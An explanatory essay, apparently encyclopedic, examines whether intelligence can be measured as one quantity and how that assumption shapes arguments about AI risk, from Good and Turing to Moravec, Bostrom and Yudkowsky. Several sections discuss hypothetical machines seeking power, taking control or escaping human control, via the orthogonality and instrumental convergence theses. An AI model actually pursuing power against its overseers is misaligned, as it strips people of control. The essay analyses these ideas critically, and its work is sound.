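# Intelligence as a Single Quantity in Arguments About AI Risk

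## What does it mean to treat intelligence as a single quantity?

Treating intelligence as a single quantity, or scalar, means using one number, or one position on a line, to represent how intelligent a system is. In everyday speech, people talk about intelligence as an amount that one person has more of than another and that a child gains every year. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does the same, describing machines that approach a human level of intelligence, pass it, and climb far above it. Psychologists have used single numbers for intelligence since the early twentieth century, chiefly the intelligence quotient (IQ), a test score that places a person relative to a reference population.

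*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the standard sources for two ideas that recur in these discussions, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

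People who argue about AI risk often leave their definitions unspoken. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitional premises implicit, against 9 per cent of their factual ones. The researchers also think that differing conceptions of intelligence help divide the two sides. It is therefore useful to spell out what a person accepts by treating intelligence as a quantity.

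### Four claims, and the scales behind them

There are at least four answers, and they ask for more and more.

1. Ranking: of any two systems, either one is more intelligent than the other or the two are level.
2. Size: the gaps between systems have a size, so that one can ask whether progress this year was larger than progress last year.
3. Multiples: phrases like "twice as intelligent" make sense.
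4. Common cause: one underlying capacity or process produces all the abilities that people count as intelligence.

Saying that one system is twice as intelligent as another assumes that intelligence has a measurable size, which in turn assumes that systems can be ranked. The common-cause claim is the boldest of the four about the world, but it is partly separate from the others. A decathlon score ranks athletes, and nobody infers from it that a single bodily substance makes people good at both the javelin and the 1,500 metres. Nor does a common cause guarantee a single ranking. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) defines intelligence realism as the view that intelligence is one universal, measurable capacity, and intelligence pluralism as the view that it is many capacities with no common measure. It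 notes that even a realist who believes in one best algorithm need not hold that all systems can be put in a single ranking, since different systems might do best under different resource limits.

Measurement theory gives an exact way to distinguish ranking, size and multiples. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they record. An ordinal scale records only order, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the numbers 1, 2, 50, 51 and so on would record the same ranking. An interval scale also records the size of differences, so the only changes allowed are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so only the multiplication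 is allowed.

Differences between Celsius temperatures are meaningful, but ratios are not. The rise from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 60 to 90, and in Fahrenheit both rises are 54 degrees. The ratio between two temperatures, however, changes with the scale. Sixty is twice thirty, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, a ratio of 1.6, and on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the hotter object is only about 10 per cent hotter. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* uses the same pair of readings to explain that the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so an object at 60 degrees Celsius is "twice as hot" as one at 30 only because of where the scale places its zero.

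Exam marks support fewer comparisons than Celsius temperatures do. Suppose one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4. The first pupil has 50 per cent more marks, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50 per cent better at maths. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses this case to show what goes wrong with scores for AI. If the test had four more easy questions that both pupils answered correctly, the lead would shrink to 10 against 8, or 25 per cent. The first pupil would still be ahead. If the test is any good, that pupil is probably better at maths and would probably also score higher on a longer or harder test.

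The size of an improvement is also ambiguous in chess, where ability seems most reliably measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the example of chess programs' Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. If a program gains 400 points per decade, its Elo rating grows linearly while its strength grows exponentially, even though both are based on the same games and rank all players in the same order. Ord concludes that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the choice of numbers for that ranking would still be open.

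None of this rules out a proper scale for intelligence. Thermoscopes, the early instruments for temperature, showed only that one thing was hotter than another. According to *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), it took Joseph Black's work, around 1760, to distinguish them from thermometers, which show how much hotter. The paper also argues that the history of temperature is a better model for mental attributes than formal measurement theory is. This precedent is encouraging for measuring minds, but the temperature scale had to come from the theory of heat, and intelligence has no theory of comparable standing.

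### "Smarter" without a number

The ranking claim is the weakest of the four, but even it can fail while some comparisons remain clear. Three imaginary systems, each marked out of 100 on four tasks, illustrate this.

| System | Translation | Proof | Debugging | Planning | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 90 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 65 |

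A is at least as good as B at every task and better at translation, proof and debugging. This relation is called dominance. It lets us call A smarter than B on the full set of tasks without deciding how much each task matters, because any weighted average that gives some weight to at least one of those three puts A ahead, and none puts B ahead.

C's rank depends on how the tasks are weighted, because C beats both A and B at translation and planning but loses to both at proof and debugging. A plain average puts C in the middle. If translation counts for 70 per cent and the other tasks for 10 per cent each, C comes first with 80, ahead of A with 78 and B with 60. If proof counts for 70 per cent instead, C comes last with 50, behind A with 72 and B with 54.

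A second weakness of averages is that they depend on how strictly each task is marked. Suppose a stricter examiner marks the proofs and gives C 10 instead of 40, leaving the other two marks unchanged. The order of the systems on every task is the same as before, but C's plain average drops to 57.5 and B overtakes it. Such re-marking does not affect dominance, which uses only the order of the systems within each task. Dominance therefore needs only an ordinal scale for each task, with no way to convert between scales.

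In measurement theory terms, the three systems have a partial order. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes measurement as mapping relations among things, such as "is at least as capable as" among AI systems, to relations among numbers. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, but dominance neither ranks A and C nor makes them equal. Giving each system a single number therefore adds a comparison that the marks do not contain.

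Definitions of superintelligence rely on something close to dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines it as systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the questions "on what tasks?" and "compared to which humans?", then requires superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. It also gives a formal score, a single number that averages performance over all computable tasks. The word "virtually" makes both definitions weaker than strict dominance because it permits exceptions, and somebody has to judge which exceptions are harmless. "Vastly" adds a claim about the size of the gap, but that claim can be made task by task.

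Strict dominance gets rarer as the list of tasks grows, because a single counterexample rules it out. Adult humans, for example, do not strictly dominate chimpanzees. The blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* concedes this but argues that it hardly matters, because humans can reshape the world and chimpanzees survive only as long as we let them. This is a fair point about power, but it narrows the comparison from all tasks to those that confer power, and which tasks those are is a separate question from who is smarter.

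### Spearman's factor and the IQ score

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, rather than having strengths and weaknesses scattered at random. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. The central table in his *General Intelligence* covers six measures: school results in classics, French, English and mathematics, a test of telling musical pitches apart, and a ranking for musical talent. Spearman computed the correlation for each of the fifteen pairs of measures, a number that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for telling pitches apart and musical talent.

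When the measures in the table are ordered from classics to music, the correlations also shrink almost without exception along each row and down each column. We would expect this pattern if every ability depended on one common factor to a different degree. If classics depends on the factor with strength *a* and French with strength *b*, and they share nothing else, their correlation should be *a* × *b*. Dividing the correlation of classics with any third subject by that of French with the same subject should therefore always give *a*/*b*. In Spearman's figures, the four ratios range from 1.02 to 1.16, which is close enough to constant to suggest a common factor.

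Spearman concluded that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity correlate because they all draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists now speak of the general factor, or *g*, which is the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Spearman's 1904 table was based on only 22 boys at one preparatory school, all of whom took music lessons, and he asked for far broader evidence before anyone accepted the result as a general law. Later testing provided that evidence for the correlations, but their cause is still disputed, and Spearman's phrase "or group of Functions" allowed for more than one. The discovery of *g* therefore does not by itself establish that the correlations have a common cause. *g* also describes a pattern of differences among people, so it can be found only in a population.

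IQ began as a quotient. The psychologist William Stern divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* gives the example of a 6-year-old who scores like an average 8-year-old and so has an IQ of 133. The formula breaks down for adults because average scores level off after adolescence while age keeps rising. A healthy 40-year-old who performed like an average 20-year-old would have an IQ of 50.

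So modern test makers instead rank the scores of a reference sample of people of about the same age and fit the ranking to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. An IQ of 130 puts someone in the top 2 per cent, and about one person in 2,300 scores 150 or higher, if the curve holds that far out.

An IQ of 150 does not mean 50 per cent more intelligence than an IQ of 100, because the 50 per cent comes from the choice of 100 as the mean. Had the test makers chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people, giving the same answers, would score 833 and 500, and the gap would look like 67 per cent. With a mean of zero, the gap could not be expressed as a percentage. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, makes the same point about scores of 130 and 100, and adds that no ratio scale of intelligence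 yet exists. Haier also distinguishes IQ from *g*, the general factor, noting that a test score is an estimate of *g* and that some tests estimate it better than others.

Researchers disagree about whether IQ supports even claims about the size of differences in intelligence. Haier calls IQ an interval scale, but also holds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. On a true interval scale, those two rises would be equal. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* argues that the scores are ordinal at best. Stevens took a position in between, that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones. Haier's own example seems to fit the ordinal label better. The distinction matters little for selecting pupils or predicting exam results, which mostly require a ranking. But claims about how fast intelligence is growing, or how far a machine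 might surpass us, require a scale that also measures the size of differences.

### Where the word occurs in the risk argument

Most versions of the standard argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic share four steps. The term "intelligence" has a slightly different role in each.

1. Machines reach a human level of intelligence and then pass it. The word marks a height on a line, with humanity at one point of it.
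2. Machines that are better than people at designing machines improve themselves, or build improved successors, quickly. Here intelligence is the thing that "explodes", so the word now goes with a speed, and a speed presupposes that gains have a size.
3. A highly intelligent machine may have any goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence is one axis of a graph and goals are the other.
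4. A machine whose goals conflict with ours gains power over us. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) the machines have the power to end human existence "given their superior intelligence", so the word names a cause, and power is its effect.

The last step is usually paired with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would still seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes this thesis in a form strong enough for the argument. That objection does not depend on whether intelligence is a single quantity. The wording of the last step also varies. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the dangerous agent is one that has "superhuman capabilities" and values power as a means, and the plural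 "capabilities" does not imply a single quantity.

Müller and Cannon doubt that "intelligence" keeps one meaning from the first step of the argument to the third. When people imagine a machine beyond human control, they think of general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. When they say that any goal is possible, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon argue that a mind with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. If the two senses differ, the premises do not combine into a valid argument. A defender can answer that a machine could be able to question its goals and still keep them, or that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough if it extends to enough domains.

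The two steps in the argument require different skills. Rapid self-improvement takes talent at AI research, while overpowering humanity takes strategy, persuasion and perhaps engineering. A machine could be excellent at AI research and mediocre at the rest. Anyone who infers the second step from the first just because both require "intelligence" is assuming that these abilities rise together, as Spearman found different abilities did among schoolboys.

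## How did early writers on machine intelligence use the idea?

### Turing and Good in the 1950s

People predicted that machines would overtake us intellectually before anyone had a scale for measuring machine intelligence. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage we should expect them to take control. This prediction requires a way to rank intelligence but no unit for measuring it, and Turing offered neither a unit nor a rate of progress. Nor did he mention in that passage that machines might design better machines, the step that later made the idea famous.

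The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, supplied that step. Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, was a lecture at IBM mostly about early artificial neural networks, and it turned to the future at the end. He argued that once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

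Good described machines getting better at design, but he did not yet call this an *intelligence* explosion. He expected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that the world would then pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. A threshold in the size of a machine does not require a scale of intelligence. The threshold led Good to recommend that people keep simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

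Elsewhere in the lecture, Good did speak of intelligence as an amount. He noted that removing part of a person's cortex often has little visible effect but "tends to decrease the general intelligence". He also believed that chimpanzees have almost as many cortical neurons as humans, which would be a reason not to judge intelligence by the number of neurons.

### Good's paragraph of 1965

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) condensed the argument into a paragraph that almost every later writer on the subject quotes. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a demanding form of dominance, since it covers every activity and every person. The word "far", like "vastly" in more recent definitions, can apply to each activity separately. "However clever" ranks people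 from dull to brilliant, but the definition does not depend on that ranking because it covers everyone.

The next step, that such a machine could design even better ones, relies on only a small part of the definition. It would hold equally well for a machine that was excellent at engineering but bad at poetry.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Here he writes as if intelligence were a single quantity, with one distance between us and the machines. Yet by his definition the first ultraintelligent machine already far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, so we would be behind before the explosion started, and the explosion could only widen the gap. If each new machine improved on its predecessor at every activity, "left far behind" would be harmless shorthand for a widening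 gap in each of them. But if the new machines improved mainly at designing machines, only the gap in that activity would have to widen. Good's conclusion can be stated without treating intelligence as a single quantity, but it then needs the extra premise that better designers would also be better at everything else, and Good gave no argument for that.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, under a heading about growth rates, although Good gave no rate. Others later added the equations. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat identified two statements that most quotations omit. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he wrote that the machine is the last invention we need make only if it is "docile enough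 to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's longtime assistant told Barrat that Good eventually changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

The rest of the paper contains many numbers, but none of them measures intelligence. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working at once as in the brain. Its instructors would teach it roughly as one teaches a child, by rewarding and punishing its responses, and it would need to be very good with language. Good compared people and computers on separate abilities, and neither was ahead on all of them. Computers were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, and people had more imagination, so he thought the best intellectual work would probably come from the two in close partnership until an ultraintelligent machine existed.

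Good came closest to treating intelligence as a scale when he discussed the cost of building machines. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary intellectual attainments, then one built "at double the cost" could fairly probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for this estimate, which assumes that superhuman attainment is not far above ordinary attainment and that more hardware can take a machine from one to the other.

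Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, which someone had estimated at £100 billion or more. He added that "the sign is uncertain". The joke has a serious point, because a machine that capable could also do enormous harm. Good also joked about brain size, writing that since a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent.

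### Solomonoff's community of scientists

Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, who had spent his career on the mathematics of inductive inference, described the explosion with equations. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lays out seven milestones, from the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting on AI to a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. The milestones in between include a general theory of problem solving, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, one that can read almost any English text, and one with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for.

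The equations have two variables. The size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, is *c*, and the computing power that a dollar buys is *x*. Both start at 1. If society spends money on artificial scientists at a rate *R*, the community grows by

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

and if more scientists make computing power cheaper faster, then

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years, as he thought was then happening. Combining the equations gives

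d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2.

Because growth depends on the square of the community's size, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time.

Solomonoff also estimated when the "infinity point" would arrive. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of one brain cost $10 million, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the community, would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of a community annually, which makes *R* 0.1 and puts the infinity point about eleven years away. He conceded that infinity was "a bit high" and expected at least hundredfold growth instead.

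Solomonoff introduced his calculation by saying that critical capabilities depend on machines being "much more intelligent than humans", but he then worked out how many scientists' worth of hardware money could buy. This number goes to infinity in his calculation, and multiples of it make sense in a way that multiples of IQ do not, since two thousand scientists are twice as many as one thousand. The weak point is the assumption that hardware equal to one brain does the work of one scientist, which Solomonoff himself doubted. In an afterthought, he wrote that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would have much more than *n* times the scientific productivity, because its parts could communicate far better than separate people can. He said he would prefer two experts in the same head to two in the same room. If he was right, the number of brain-equivalents understates what a large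 machine could do, by an unknown amount.

### Insects, humans and instructions per second

In the 1990s several writers measured intelligence by computing power and placed animals on that scale. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the most influential conversion from brains to computing power. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, because biologists understood it well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. A retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers to reach that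 level before 2030.

The last step depends heavily on whether one scales by volume or by number of neurons. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give an answer a hundred times smaller. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he later wrote that he had switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

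Moravec also looked for confirmation in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An ordinary computer would need 3 million MIPS to evaluate moves as fast as Deep Blue did, which is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the near-equal match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The fraction is one of Moravec's numbers divided by the other, and if his estimate for a brain had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

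Moravec's chart of "natural and artificial thinkers" has two axes, processing speed and memory. But he held that computers and nervous systems alike tend to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, which would put most of them near a single diagonal line. Each animal's position shows the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. Moravec pointed out that the comparison is not symmetrical. A computer of 100 million MIPS might be programmed to think like a human, but a human doing general-purpose calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS. The same person therefore has two ratings, one for the computer needed to imitate them and one for their own performance when imitating a computer, and these differ by a factor of a hundred trillion.

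Moravec pictured human ability as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Advancing computer performance is a flood rising over it. Moravec needed a single quantity only for the machines, whose ability is the water level, because human competence varies by task. He justified it by saying that computers are universal machines whose potential extends evenly over all tasks. This is true of what a computer could in principle run, but it does not mean that the programs people know how to write will improve evenly.

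The step from computing power to intelligence is easiest to see in comparisons with insects. Moravec wrote that the power available to AI programs had stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, "barely insect power", and used this to explain the field's slow progress. (The same article equates a housefly with 100 MIPS.) Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, quoted Moravec on this stall and wrote that computers in the 1970s had the computing power of insects and "also achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". Bostrom did not test the second claim. Programs of that period proved theorems and played chess, which no insect can do, but no robot of the time could fly around a room and land on a bowl, as a housefly can. An insect and a 1970s computer might have had similar processing power without performing equally well at any particular task.

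Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He said the scientific community doesn't qualify, because it does worse than one person in many fields and cannot, for example, hold a conversation in real time. This definition treats intelligence as a profile of abilities, but his forecast compared total computing power. He took Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, as the lower bound and obtained an upper bound of 10¹⁷ by multiplying the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, the firing rate and the bits per signal. He predicted that the fastest supercomputers would pass these marks between 2004 and 2024.

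Bostrom did not think that hardware was enough. He noted that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than ours but lack human-level language and abstract understanding. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower estimate for the brain, but he could see no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Nobody supposed that the machine had human intelligence. The lack of a breakthrough does not refute his forecast, since he had allowed up to a decade more for AI researchers to get such machines, and more time after that for the software.

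The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these comparisons to a wide public with charts of the computing power that $1,000 buys, on which he marked the levels of various animal brains. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and the human race at 10²⁶, the total for 10 billion brains. It predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of the human race around 2049. It then moves from calculations per second to intelligence, predicting that nonbiological intelligence will be "billions of times more powerful" than the biological kind before mid-century. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, complained that people argue about where on the curve the animal labels should go and hardly ever about whether brains belong on it.

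A reasonable defence of the charts is that if hardware is what holds AI back, the date at which computers match a brain's computing power is a useful guide to when AI might match a brain, whatever intelligence turns out to be. Moravec could point out that machine vision and speech recognition had improved as computers got faster. The economist Robin Hanson questioned this argument. In an exchange of comments, Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed whose computer was supposed to set the pace. Hanson observed that if it was the median researcher's, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest.

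### Faster or smarter?

Of the writers who relied on hardware trends, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished most clearly between speed and intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, basing his prediction largely on the steady improvement of computers. He quoted Good's paragraph, including the proviso about docility, and objected that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He also reported that experts at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. Some put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of it, while others conjectured that the gap might be as large as ten.

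Vinge called a mind like ours that merely ran faster "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever produce a human insight. He evidently thought it would not, unless the dog's mind was cleverly rewired first. Yet the fast dog might perform far more instructions per second than an ordinary human. Written intelligence tests would not have measured the difference either, because Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any of them.

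Kurzweil also distinguished speed from intelligence, but he gave both a number. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he imagined a thousand scientists, each "a thousand times more intelligent" than today's and operating a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. Once they became a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour would yield a century of progress. These results follow from the speeds alone, since a year at a thousand times normal speed is a thousand years of thought, and an hour at a million times normal speed is about 114 years. Kurzweil did not explain how anyone would recognise a thousandfold or millionfold gain in intelligence.

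### Objections from inside AI

Several founders of AI did not find it useful to treat intelligence as a quantity. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that there was "no generally accepted theory" of intelligence, and he divided the subject into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He took the word to mean little more than the performances we happen to respect but do not understand. On that view, whether a machine counts as intelligent depends as much on the observer as on the machine, and an activity can stop counting as intelligent once someone explains how it works.

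One of the best-known predictions of machines rising through levels of intelligence is attributed to Marvin Minsky. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. Minsky maintained that the magazine had misquoted him, as the historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier both record. Millions of readers saw the prediction in 1970, but it is poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

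Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, had written the early chatbot ELIZA and been dismayed by how seriously people took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he attacked IQ, arguing that the idea of measuring intelligence on a simple linear scale had confused scientists and the public and done great harm, especially in education. He held that intelligence means nothing until one specifies a domain of thought and action. A machine does not grow up in a human body or family, so its domains would differ from ours, and the two could not be measured on a common scale. This is a strong objection to a chart with insects at one end and humans at the other. It is a weaker objection to Good's definition, which already compares machines with humans activity by activity, unless there are human activities that machines can never do, as Weizenbaum thought.

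John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, was far more optimistic about machines than Weizenbaum but agreed that intelligence is not one thing. On a question-and-answer page he kept at Stanford and last revised in 2007, he wrote that intelligence involves many mechanisms and that researchers had learned how to make computers carry out only some of them. He also denied that programs have IQs. He noted that children who can repeat a long string of digits tend to do well at other mental tasks, perhaps because the test measures how much information they can handle at once, but that repeating digits is trivial for even a very limited computer.

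## How was machine intelligence given a definition and a scale?

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, collected 71 definitions of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists were "black boxes containing human parts". A definition that mentions judgement or understanding is little help with machines, because we know those abilities mainly from people. Legg and Yudkowsky each proposed a definition that mentions no human abilities, and Yudkowsky also drew a single scale for humans and machines.

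### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, defined optimization power as the ability to steer the future into outcomes ranked high in a preference ordering. He proposed to measure it by how small a target a process hits in the space of possibilities. His example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost every way of arranging those atoms would produce something that isn't a car, so the Corolla's designers hit a tiny target in a huge space.

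To calculate it, list every possible outcome and rank them all by the system's preferences. Then count the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divide by the total:

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top one in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. One in the top one in a million scores about 20 bits. Each further bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. The worst outcome scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good.

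The score depends on how we list the outcomes, even though the measure has a unit and a zero and so looks like a ratio scale. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel to the right flat in a building of 1,024 flats. The same delivery scores 10 bits if we list one outcome per flat, but 1 bit if we list only "right flat" and "wrong flat". If we list each of the four rooms in every wrong flat separately, there are 4,093 outcomes and it scores almost exactly 12 bits.

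Changing how we list the possible outcomes cannot reverse a ranking within a single task. If one robot achieves a better outcome than another, every outcome at least as good as the first robot's is also at least as good as the second's, so the first robot scores at least as many bits on any list. But rankings across tasks can change, because whether the robot or a chess program showed more optimization power depends on how finely we list deliveries and chess positions.

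Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) acknowledges that the calculation needs a "measure of the space of outcomes" as well as a preference ordering. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) discusses a natural choice, weighting each outcome by its probability if the system did nothing. A score of 2 bits then means there was a one in four chance of an outcome at least this good without the system's action. Listing rooms separately no longer matters, because the rooms share the probability of their flat. But somebody has to supply the probabilities. A commenter on the post observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and called working out the default distribution "the entire problem". The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely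 better than the worst.

Readers also found cases in which an agent's optimization power does not match its intelligence. One, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now steer the future better than Einstein, but is no cleverer than before. The same reader imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a particular coin from landing heads. Its optimization power is at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around a star to power its search for any sign that the coin survived.

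Another reader compared two tasks that each require producing ten million binary digits. If the digits must all be the same, only two strings qualify, and success earns 9,999,999 bits. If they must encode a pleasant song in MP3 format, far more strings qualify, so success earns fewer bits, although the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial only because we immediately think of a short program for it, and that it would be the harder one for someone trying strings at random. He thought that how impressive a solution seems to people was a separate and more complicated matter.

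Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a count of bits in one domain does not by itself measure it. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but human optimization works across domains, since an engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Human optimization is also more efficient than natural selection, which produced the butterfly, something no engineer can yet build, but needed a global ecosystem and vast amounts of time.

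Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, to account for efficiency. He had once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and he thought this counted the system's resources as its achievements. The same objection could be made to Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts of computing power.

The two conditions make the definition more plausible but harder to turn into a number. Dividing by resources requires some way to add up time, energy and memory. Comparing performance across domains requires a way to convert between bits in chess and bits in engineering. Yudkowsky supplied neither, and he accepted that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small, formal domains.

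In 2013 Yudkowsky warned that he had invented the definition for other purposes and that it might not suit the debate about an intelligence explosion. The narrowness of a target does not correspond very directly to most of what we can observe in history, so he thought it might be wiser to reason about the growth of quantities that we can observe. He compared the problem to that of early scientists asking why fire is hot, who would build a possibly wrong answer into the question if they defined fire as the release of phlogiston. To pose the question without his formula, he suggested thinking of intelligence as "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", but he still spoke of it as an amount, which a machine might have "in large quantities".

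### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence from psychologists had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They regarded intelligence as the effect of abilities such as memory and reasoning, and did not require any particular set of them.

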